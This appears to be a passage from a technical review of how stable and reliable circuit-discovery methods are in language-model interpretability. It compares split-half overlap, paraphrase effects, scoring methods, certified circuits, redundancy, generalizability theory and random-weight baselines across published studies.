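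The team randomly split each task's pairs into two halves, found the top 100 edges on each half, and repeated this ten times. They then merged edges that connect the same two components at different positions and calculated the Jaccard index. Each task had the same number of pairs for every model.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Preference | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 61.7% | 75.2% | 43.5% | 59.2% |
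| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4% | – | 77.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 25.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6% | 30.7% | 58.9% | 28.7% | 34.3% |
| *Prompt pairs, both halves* | *145* | *186* | *189* | *150* | *145* |

The standard deviation over the ten splits was between 2.6 and 8.9 percentage points. Random sets of edges overlapped by 0.5% to 6.8%, so every figure is well above chance. Overlap varied too much across models and tasks for a single figure to describe the method's reliability. With the same number of review pairs, it was 77.5% in one model and 22.4% in another, and in Gemma-3-12B it ranged from 22.4% to 77.2% depending on the task.

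The paper describes these results generously. It calls the overlap for the two Qwen models "uniformly high", including the figures of about 43% for preference, where roughly 60% of each circuit's edges also appear in the circuit from the other sample. It calls Gemma-3-12B's circuits for preference and reviews "stable", although their overlaps of 25.6% and 22.4% mean that about 60% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. These descriptions make sense only in comparison with chance. If a researcher published one of the Gemma circuits as a list of edges, most of the list would probably change with a new sample of this size.

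### Lower overlap in the larger Gemma model

Gemma-3-27B had a lower overlap than Gemma-3-12B on entailment and similarity. The paper suggests that the larger model has several equivalent pathways for making a judgement, and that a different selection of them is found on each half of the data. It does not interpret the lower overlap as instability. As evidence, it notes that the components at the ends of the edges overlapped more than the edges did. For Gemma-3-27B, the overlap on grammar was 65.4% for components and 33.6% for edges, and on similarity it was 66.5% for components and 58.9% for edges.

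This explanation is plausible, but higher overlap between components is weak evidence for it, because some of the increase is expected by chance. A better test would be to run the circuit from one half on the prompts from the other. If the pathways are equivalent, both circuits should reproduce the model's ratings equally well. Even then, another researcher with different prompts would report a different list of edges.

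The number of edges compared may matter as much as redundancy. In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five edges recovered nearly all of the model's judgement on the preference task. Most of the top 100 edges being compared therefore add very little, and their order could easily change from one half to the other. The 28.7% overlap doesn't show whether the five important edges appeared in both halves.

The paper warns that split-half overlap measures how stable the scores are, not how good a circuit is. Its results support this. Gemma-3-27B's preference circuit had low overlap but reproduced the model's judgement, while Gemma-3-12B's circuit for reviews recovered almost none of the model's judgement, even though its overlap rose to 46.5% with more data.

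### More prompts and coarser comparisons

Using 500 review pairs instead of 145 raised the share of edges in common from about 37% to 63%. The paper's main text describes overlap as comparable across sample sizes, but this result in the appendix is a clear exception. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image-processing network, where the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rose steadily with the number of images used to find them.

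Comparing components instead of edges also usually gives higher figures. *CircuitKIT* applied EAP-IG to whole components in several model families, with two tasks per family. Across three seeds, the average Jaccard index was between 0.80 and 0.92 in all 12 combinations. These results are compatible with the much lower figures for edges because they support a less specific claim. Two researchers may agree that an attention head takes part in a task but disagree about which other components it communicates with.

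Sampling error also affects comparisons between tasks. In *Judge Circuits*, circuits for different grading tasks overlapped by 24% to 49%. When circuits found on two halves of the same task's data overlap by only 25%, a 25% overlap with another task's circuit is no evidence that the model uses different edges for the two tasks.

### Paraphrased instructions

*Judge Circuits* also tested whether its circuits depended on the exact wording of the prompts, using two variants of the prompts for three of the tasks. The first variant reworded the instruction, for example by telling the model to rate a sentence's grammatical acceptability instead of asking how acceptable it is. The second also renamed the labels, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". The table gives the overlap of the top 100 edges with the original circuit.

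| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Renaming the labels lowered the edge overlap by a further 10 to 28 percentage points, although a label such as "Sentence:" barely affects what the model is supposed to judge. The components overlapped by 51% to 83% across both changes, so the edges again changed more than the components they connect.

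The paper concludes that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does, and it treats the split-half overlap as a ceiling for the paraphrase test. The two tests aren't directly comparable, however, because the split halves contain different sentences, while the reworded prompts contain the same sentences as the originals. If the wording had no effect, a fixed network would give the same circuit and the overlap would be 100%. In the paraphrase test, the whole shortfall from 100% shown in the table therefore comes from the wording.

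The split-half figure isn't a true ceiling either. For Gemma-3-12B on grammar, circuits found on the original and reworded prompts overlapped by 56.2%, but circuits found on the two halves overlapped by only 34.9%. Each half contained fewer pairs than the full set used for the paraphrase test, and the halves shared no sentences.

### Different edges, similar behaviour

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't necessarily mean they work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found on different groups of inputs and ran each on the other groups. Pairs of circuits with a Jaccard index as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs. Within a model, the overlap between two circuits was almost unrelated to how well one worked on the other's inputs.

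A result calculated from a whole circuit can also be more stable than the circuit's list of edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of sparse autoencoder features to build steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. It did this twice for each of two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, using different random draws of example texts. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the two sets of edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each vector averages the directions of many features, so replacing some of the edges barely changes it.

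A circuit can also contain nearly all the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues took the circuit researchers had found by hand for identifying indirect objects and looked for the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of its components. The EAP circuit had a faithfulness of zero. Overlap counts every component or edge equally, but a model's output may depend heavily on one of them, such as the edge from the input to the first feed-forward layer.

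Mahale reached a less reassuring conclusion than *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* about circuits with different edges. Mahale varied the settings of the analysis as well as the sample of prompts, and found that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two studies varied different things, so both results may be right. Even so, a researcher who finds two circuits with different edges can't assume they are interchangeable, and has to test this by running each one on the other's prompts.

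## Why circuits change and what makes them more stable

Two samples of prompts can yield different circuits for at least four reasons. The scores may be noisy, the samples may be too small, different prompts may use different parts of the network, or several parts may be able to do the same job. These causes can occur together, but addressing each one takes a different change to the experiment.

| Cause | What should help |
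|---|---|
| Noisy scoring | A more exact score on the same prompts |
| Too few prompts | More prompts of the same kind |
| Different circuits for different prompts | A separate circuit for each kind of prompt |
| Interchangeable parts | Perhaps nothing, but each half's circuit should work on the other half's prompts |

### A score that follows each edge's own path

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the researchers tested whether a better score would make circuits more stable. Because EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the edge's total change in activity, it treats the edge as if it changed by the same amount in every step from the altered prompt to the original. Their alternative, called conductance, uses the actual change in each step:

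EAP-IG score = (aₘ − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁) / m

conductance score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₘ₋₁(aₘ − aₘ₋₁)

Here aₖ is the edge's activity after k steps, and gₖ is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activity. In the paper's example, the output is the sum of contributions from two edges, and the input moves in three equal steps.

| | Edge 1: change | Edge 1: slope | Edge 2: change | Edge 2: slope |
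|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge 1 contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 to the output and edge 2 contributes 1. Exact patching and conductance both give these values. EAP-IG gives edge 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and edge 2 a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which ranks them in the wrong order. The paper's EAP-IG figures are three times as large for both edges. Most of edge 1's change happens where the slope is zero, which EAP-IG doesn't account for.

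The team proved that conductance ranks edges by their exact patching effects when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Later layers of a real network combine edges in more complicated ways, so the proof is a reason to prefer conductance but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

Stability was measured by finding a circuit on each of four samples of 1,000 prompts and averaging the Jaccard index over the six pairs. The test covered three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with templates kept separate. Circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG. Both methods used the same prompts and 200 steps, so the improvement must come from the scoring.

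The steadier circuits were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, conductance gave more faithful circuits on nearly all the subject–verb agreement templates, but the results on the other two tasks were inconclusive. The team points out that patching the excluded edges puts the network on a different path from the one used to calculate the scores. Better approximations can't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in exact scores.

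### Variation that more prompts can remove

If a circuit changes because its edges' average scores are imprecise, a larger sample should make it more stable, as it did for review ratings in the study of judging models.

Sampling error is easy to mistake for evidence that a task has no unique circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the names in the indirect object prompts and reran EAP on GPT-2. The overlap between the resulting circuits fell as they allowed more edges. They took this as evidence against a unique circuit, since the names are irrelevant to the task. But sampling error would have the same effect, because a larger circuit includes more edges with nearly equal scores, and the order of those edges depends on the particular names. Using more names for each circuit would help tell the two explanations apart, because overlap should rise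 if sampling error is the cause.

The number of prompts a researcher needs also depends on what counts as a component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of components each time. The components that appeared in at least half of these circuits covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

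One prompt reveals most of the heads and layers that recur across prompts, but most of its top neurons are specific to that prompt. Two halves with 500 prompts each may disagree less about neurons than two single prompts do, because averaging can pick out a neuron with a small but consistent effect. Removing the few neurons that did recur hurt performance on most tasks much more than removing random ones.

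### Templates that use different circuits

Adding prompts improves stability less when the prompts rely on different edges. Suppose 100 edges score 1 on template A and 0 on template B, another 100 do the reverse, and a researcher keeps the 100 edges with the highest average scores. If 55% of the prompts in one half use template A, A's edges average 0.55 and B's average 0.45, so the circuit contains only A's edges. If 45% of the prompts in the other half use template A, its circuit contains only B's edges, and the two circuits don't overlap. The halves would give identical circuits if the researcher kept 200 edges or analysed each template separately.

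*Demystifying Variance* provides evidence that this happens in real models. The team found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task and compared every pair of circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the overlap within groups too. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks.

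The agreement templates differ in which noun the verb must agree with. After "The author from the offices", the verb must agree with the first noun, "author". After "The teachers the parent", it must agree with the second, "parent", as in "the teachers the parent likes". A model may need different heads to look back past a noun than to read the one just before the verb.

The agreement templates formed only two clear groups in GPT-2 small, so a few circuits might cover most of the wordings people use for a task. The team therefore goes further than the evidence in concluding that finding a complete circuit may be impossible because people can express a task in countless ways.

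They also tested whether sparse training, which sets most of a model's weights to zero, makes a model use one circuit for every template. The two Python tasks were closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard index for pairs of prompts from different templates.

| Model | Quotation marks | else / elif |
|---|---|---|
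| Ordinary (dense) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The first two models predict text about equally well, and sparsity did not increase overlap. Cutting the weights from 3.7 to 0.9 million did increase it, but overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may be reusing the same parts across tasks. The paper describes these overlaps as low, although random circuits of this size would score about 0.03. An index of 0.31 to 0.45 means two templates share roughly half to three fifths of their edges, so not every model separates its circuits as sharply as GPT-2 small does.

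### Why paraphrases gave an index near 0.80

Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, while the overlap between circuits from different groups of templates was near zero. The two experiments differed in several ways, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Paraphrase experiment | Template experiment |
|---|---|---|
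| Each circuit comes from | Scores averaged over a set of prompts | One prompt |
| Tasks | Indirect objects and Greater-Than | The same two and subject–verb agreement |
| Typical circuit size | About 7 to 21 edges | Hundreds to thousands of edges |
| What changes | Wording | Sentence pattern, and sometimes which noun matters |

The choice of tasks may account for much of the gap. The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task with the clearest separation. Averaging also hides differences between wordings, because two sets of prompts with a similar mixture of wordings will have similar average scores even if each wording uses its own edges. A circuit of seven edges may also contain only edges that every wording needs, while one of 800 can include edges specific to a template.

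A fair comparison of circuits across wordings would use one scoring method, find an averaged circuit for each wording, and report how much the circuits overlap at several sizes. It would include both paraphrases that preserve the grammar and templates that change it.

### Voting over random subsets

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept that borderline components will appear in some circuits and not others, and leave those components out. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits.

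1. Make 1,000 reduced prompt sets by deleting each prompt independently with probability p.
2. Find a circuit on each reduced set.
3. Calculate each component's inclusion probability, the share of these circuits that contain it.
4. Include the component if its inclusion probability is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Exclude it if the probability is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit omits components on which the procedure abstains.

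In the earlier example, heads C, D, E and F had nearly equal scores, and the four-head circuit had room for only two of them. Each would appear in about half of the 1,000 circuits, so the procedure would abstain on all four heads. It would then return a circuit of just A and B on both halves.

The paper also derives a guarantee for changes to the prompt set. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r prompts. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every prompt that differs, and the old and new sets then leave the same prompts behind. An inclusion probability can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ stays above one half if

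τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the number of changes the guarantee covers:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.60 and τ = 0.95, as in the main image experiments, r is 1. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, as in one of the GPT-2 experiments, r is 9.

### Limits of the guarantee

Anani and colleagues state that the whole certified circuit stays the same after up to r changes, but their proof only shows that a component's inclusion probability stays above one half, whereas the circuit requires it to be above τ. Suppose a method always selects a certain edge unless one odd prompt is present. Without that prompt, the edge's inclusion probability is 1. If each prompt is deleted with probability p = 0.60, adding the odd prompt lowers the edge's inclusion probability to 0.60, because the prompt survives in 40% of the reduced sets. The procedure then abstains and the edge disappears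 from the circuit, even though r = 1 allows for one change.

The largest guarantees come from runs that use almost no data. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the reported guarantee is r = 59 for a set of 100 prompts, with p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95. At that setting, a reduced set contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of the sets are empty. A component can pass the 95% threshold only if the method also selects it in most of the empty runs. If the software redraws empty sets instead of using them, the formula overstates the guarantee.

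Even 59 changes would not cover a completely new sample of 100 prompts, so the guarantee can't replace a split-half test. The team also measured stability by repeating the vote for 100 image classes, using 40 seeds to vary the random deletions, and found an average Jaccard index of 0.973. Because the images stayed the same, this shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to make the vote stable, but not that new images would give the same circuit. In a more relevant test, the team found circuits again on other collections of images. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on one collection where both varied widely. Both tests used image-recognition networks.

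In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect-object task reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the model's edges, compared with 30% of edges for ordinary EAP-IG. On a harder version with distracting text, the certified circuit's accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary EAP-IG. The team chose p and τ by accuracy on the evaluation prompts, which favours the certified circuits somewhat.

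The strict threshold seems to help beyond the effect of averaging, since a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 reduced sets gave less accurate circuits on all five collections of images. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit, because a researcher can store each image's scores and reuse them.

Abstention can leave out too much when components share a job. If the model needs any two of heads C to F, each may look optional on its own, and the certified circuit will then omit all four.

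### The redundancy objection

If the two halves of the data yield different heads that have the same function, the list of heads is unreliable, but the claim about how the model performs the task could still be true.

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits that could identify indirect objects with every other edge set to zero. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%, about twice the chance level. Both gave the right answer on every prompt.

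One theoretical explanation is that a network's answer depends on a sum of many contributions, and different subsets of them can have nearly the same sum. A subset also only has to give the right name a higher score than the wrong one, which many subsets can do.

Circuits vary less when they have to reproduce more of the model's output, so much of the apparent redundancy comes from loose requirements. With another search method, circuits that only had to give the right answer had a Jaccard index as low as 0.06. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for all next tokens, the lowest index was 0.34.

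Removing the first circuit's edges from GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained, so the two were not independent backups. Some of the few edges they share may be essential. Chen and colleagues found a path of three edges that reached 86.7% accuracy by itself, and removing it from their circuits lowered average accuracy to 52%. However, when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each order that included none of the three edges.

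The three-edge path runs through head 10.7, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of the correct name in the full model. A circuit running alone can evidently produce the right answer through a path that has a different role in the full model.

### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

The interpretability company Goodfire changed a large model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba by removing 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested redundancy among neurons, asking how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

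The questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character, had two steps. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values from the simpler question of who the main character is. Using only 12 neurons made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, overwriting all 12 changed the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did.

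In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is exploratory.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. The neurons' separate effects roughly added up, so suppose each of the 12 lowers the correct answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 5, any six neurons reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of six. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight of the same neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. Separate subsets may therefore show only that the full group has more than enough effect to reverse the lead, not that the model contains two copies of a mechanism.

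These results partly support the redundancy objection. Two researchers could each find a few neurons that change the same answer, with no overlap between their sets. But all the subsets came from one group selected on one prompt, so Yavuz's experiment doesn't show which neurons researchers would select using separate halves of a prompt set. The effects did carry over to rephrased questions, where the ranking of subsets by effect correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 with the original ranking. The same neurons had little effect on unrelated questions.

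### Swapping circuits between halves

When researchers swap two circuits to test whether they are equivalent, each circuit has an advantage on the prompts used to select it, so the fairest comparison uses a third set of prompts.

1. Divide the prompts into three parts, keeping the same mixture of templates in each. Find circuits on the first two.
2. Run both circuits on the third part, and compare their outputs with each other and with the full model's on every prompt.
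3. Do the same with control circuits of equal size, including random ones and ones found on other tasks.
4. Report the results separately for each template.

| Result on the third part | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both circuits match the model, and the controls do not | The differing parts are interchangeable |
| The circuits work on different templates | Different templates use different mechanisms |
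| Neither circuit matches the model | The selection was mostly noise, or the circuits are too small |
| The controls do equally well | The test can't identify a circuit specific to the task |

The comparison should include the models' mistakes or how far the correct answer leads the alternatives, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they work in unrelated ways.

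Controls from other tasks matter because many components are important for almost every task. Li and Subramani removed circuits made of heads and feed-forward layers and measured the loss of accuracy. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits like these, a successful swap between halves would be weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific.

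Random controls alone can also be misleading. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which lowered a model's lead for the correct capital city by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals changed nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

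*Demystifying Variance* includes a swap between two single prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. The figures below give the probability of the right verbs minus that of the wrong ones.

| | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Its own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

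The swap worked reasonably well in one direction and failed in the other, so these circuits are not interchangeable. The team concludes that the senators circuit pushed the teachers prompt towards the wrong verb. But every edge outside the circuit carried activity from an altered prompt that favours the wrong verb, so a circuit with no effect could also give a negative result. Telling these two explanations apart requires the score on the altered prompt, which the published comparison doesn't include.

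If two circuits pass the swap test, removing them from the full model can show whether they are spares. If they are, removing either one should do little damage, and removing both should do a lot. The three edges that Chen and colleagues studied in GPT-2 show why it is necessary to test removing both. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

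## Errors that agreement between halves does not reveal

An error that both halves share counts as true score, and the halves usually differ only in their prompts. Both use the same network, scoring method and settings, and often the same prompt templates.

Suppose a scoring method adds 0.1 to the score of every head in the late layers. Those heads will rank too high on both halves. The correlation between halves will usually rise too, because the error makes the heads look more different than they are. Using more prompts would make the ranking more precise but would not correct it.

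### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory puts all error into a single term, while generalizability theory gives each source of error its own variance. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) dates the first article on the theory, by Cronbach and two colleagues, to 1963.

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with a writing test in which several raters mark every answer to several essay questions. The questions and the raters are the test's facets, meaning sets of conditions that could have been different. In Brennan's invented data, people's average scores over all possible questions and raters have a variance of 0.25. People's relative standing also changes from question to question, with a variance of 0.15, and from rater to rater, with a variance of 0.04. The remaining variance is 0.12. With three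 questions and two raters, the error variance is

0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

and the generalizability coefficient, the counterpart of reliability, is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. This coefficient applies to rankings. Some questions are also harder for everyone and some raters stricter with everyone, which matters if people have to reach a fixed mark. Counting those shifts as error lowers the coefficient to 0.68.

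For a network, components such as attention heads take the place of people, templates take the place of questions, and analysis settings, such as the choice of what to substitute for a head's output, take the place of raters. Suppose the lasting differences between heads have a variance of 1. The heads' relative importance also changes between templates, with a variance of 0.5, and between settings, with a variance of 1. Everything else, mainly differences between prompts from the same template, adds a residual variance of 10 to each individual score.

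A researcher uses two templates, 100 prompts from each, and one setting. The heads' average scores then have a variance of

1 + 0.5/2 + 1/1 + 10/200 = 2.30

If the researcher splits each template's prompts at random, the two halves share the first three terms, which add up to 2.25. Each half has 100 prompts, so its residual variance is 10/100, or 0.10. The halves correlate at 2.25/2.35 = 0.96, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.98. But the total variance for all 200 prompts is 2.30, and only 1 of that comes from differences that would persist with other templates and settings, so the coefficient for that broader claim is 1/2.30 = 0.43.

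The next table shows how strongly the scores from this analysis would correlate with those from a second analysis of the same size.

| What the second analysis changes | Variance in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2.25 | 0.98 |
| Prompts and templates | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Setting | 1.30 | 0.57 |
| Prompts, templates and setting | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Putting all the prompts from each template in the same half would reveal the error due to templates, and the corrected reliability would fall to 0.87. No split of the prompts would reveal the error due to the setting, because the researcher used only one setting.

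The 0.98 figure is correct for a claim about these two templates under this one setting. In Brennan's example, the coefficient likewise rises from 0.74 to 0.88 for someone who always uses the same three essay questions, but that person can no longer generalize the results to other questions. Brennan adds that treating both facets as fixed makes no sense, because the error would then be zero by definition.

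### What more prompts cannot fix

A researcher who has estimated the variances can use the same arithmetic to predict how well other designs would do. The last two rows below are for designs that run the same 200 prompts under all five settings, so the extra settings don't reduce the residual.

| Templates | Prompts in total | Settings | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.44 |
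| 10 | 200 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 200 | 5 | 0.77 |

Using ten times as many prompts raises the coefficient by only 0.01, while adding four settings raises it by 0.23. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a rise from 0.43 to 0.88 with 2,000 prompts. The formula holds only if all the error shrinks as the test gets longer, but adding prompts from the same templates reduces only the residual error.

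Estimating the variances requires scores for every component on every template under every setting. Two settings are enough for the calculation but give a very imprecise estimate, so Brennan recommends sampling many conditions of each facet. For language models that label and grade material, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends starting with a small pilot study of whatever varies in practice, but cautions that the results depend on which prompts and grading models the pilot includes.

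Researchers must also decide which settings to compare. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the writing of language learners, limits the comparison to conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Two qualified raters can reasonably be treated as equally acceptable, but two settings sometimes can't. For example, the two directions of activation patching test different things, so a difference between their results may be a finding about the component. And if one setting is wrong, including it in the average makes the scores worse.

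### A claim that changed with the analysis

The largest test of analysis settings is Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, which examines whether circuit findings are consistent enough for companies to file with regulators. It covers one behaviour, indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and combined them:

- six methods of scoring edges
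- 22 ways of replacing activity: two that need no altered prompts, and five that each work with four kinds of altered prompt
- four measures of a circuit's performance
- three rules for choosing its size
- two variants of the prompts
- five seeds, which determine the sample of prompts

Multiplying these gives 15,840 analyses. Mahale's preregistered plan had 18,480, but a seventh scoring method crashed every time. No circuit satisfied the rule for choosing a size in 8,279 of the analyses, which left 7,561.

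A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate it and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. This produced nine different claims. The most common was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41% of analyses), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and two randomly chosen analyses produced different claims 73% of the time. If all nine claims had been equally common, that figure would have been 89%.

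Mahale then calculated how often two analyses would disagree if both made the same choice on one item.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different claims | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7316 | – |
| Measure of performance | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Way of replacing activity | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Scoring method | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Rule for circuit size | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Kind of altered prompt | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
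| Variant of the prompts | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Seed for sampling prompts | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

A split-half test varies only the seed, and holding the seed fixed made almost no difference to how often two analyses disagreed. Holding the performance measure fixed reduced disagreement the most, but two analyses still disagreed 59% of the time.

New prompts may still change a claim even though fixing the seed reduces disagreement only slightly. Suppose a separate coin toss determined the claim in each analysis. Fixing the seed would not reduce disagreement, because analyses that differed in other choices would still have separate tosses, yet changing only the seed would change the claim half the time. The table shows that no seed consistently favours particular claims. To find out how much a new sample of prompts matters under one set of choices, a researcher has to compare analyses that differ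 only in the seed.

The method of replacing activity and the kind of altered prompt together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the measure of performance accounted for less than 1%. Different choices had the most effect on the claims, so someone who looked only at circuit size to decide what to standardize would miss the choices that most affected the claims.

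### How much of the disagreement is about size

The two most common claims about early and late layers, which Mahale regards as contradictory, also describe circuits of very different sizes. If the ten most important edges are in late layers and the next few thousand are mostly in early ones, a strict cut-off gives a sparse late circuit and a loose one gives a distributed early circuit. Both claims could therefore come from the same ranking of edges by importance.

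Size does not explain all of the disagreement, however. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the claim to the dominant layers, two analyses still disagreed 27% of the time. That figure is an average over very different cases. The table below covers the full claims, and its last column gives the disagreement between randomly chosen circuits of the same size.

| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
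|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |
| **All sizes, compared within each size** | **7,561** | **27%** | **42%** |

Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones overall, which Mahale takes as evidence that they carry information. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more involve all 156 of the model's heads and feed-forward layers, so they always produce the same claim, and their perfect agreement is not evidence that they carry information.

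The exact percentages also depend on the mixture of analyses. Comprehensiveness, one measure of performance, was used in a quarter of the original analyses but in 52% of those that yielded a claim, because most circuits failed under the other three measures. The calculation weights these analyses equally, although researchers don't choose all the options equally often. The results cover one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it, so there is no evidence yet on whether larger models would show more or less disagreement.

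### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. To demonstrate the error, they had tested many voxels without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

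Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that many interpretability methods have a similar problem, because they produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In their simplest demonstration, they ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of BERT with random weights. A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a network's activity, separated positive from negative sentences better than chance.

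A split-half test would probably have exposed the salmon result as spurious. The voxels appeared active by chance, and the same voxels would seldom do so in both halves of the data. The random BERT result is different, because the probe still worked on sentences it had not been trained on.

The probe works because a network with random weights still processes its input consistently. Every time the word "terrible" appears, the network converts it to the same list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The layers above then transform that list in an arbitrary but fixed way. Reviews containing "terrible" therefore tend to produce similar activity, and a probe trained on one half of the reviews can predict sentiment in the other. The activity does contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training put it there.

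Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, provide evidence that consistent treatment of tokens matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave a token new random numbers each time it occurred.

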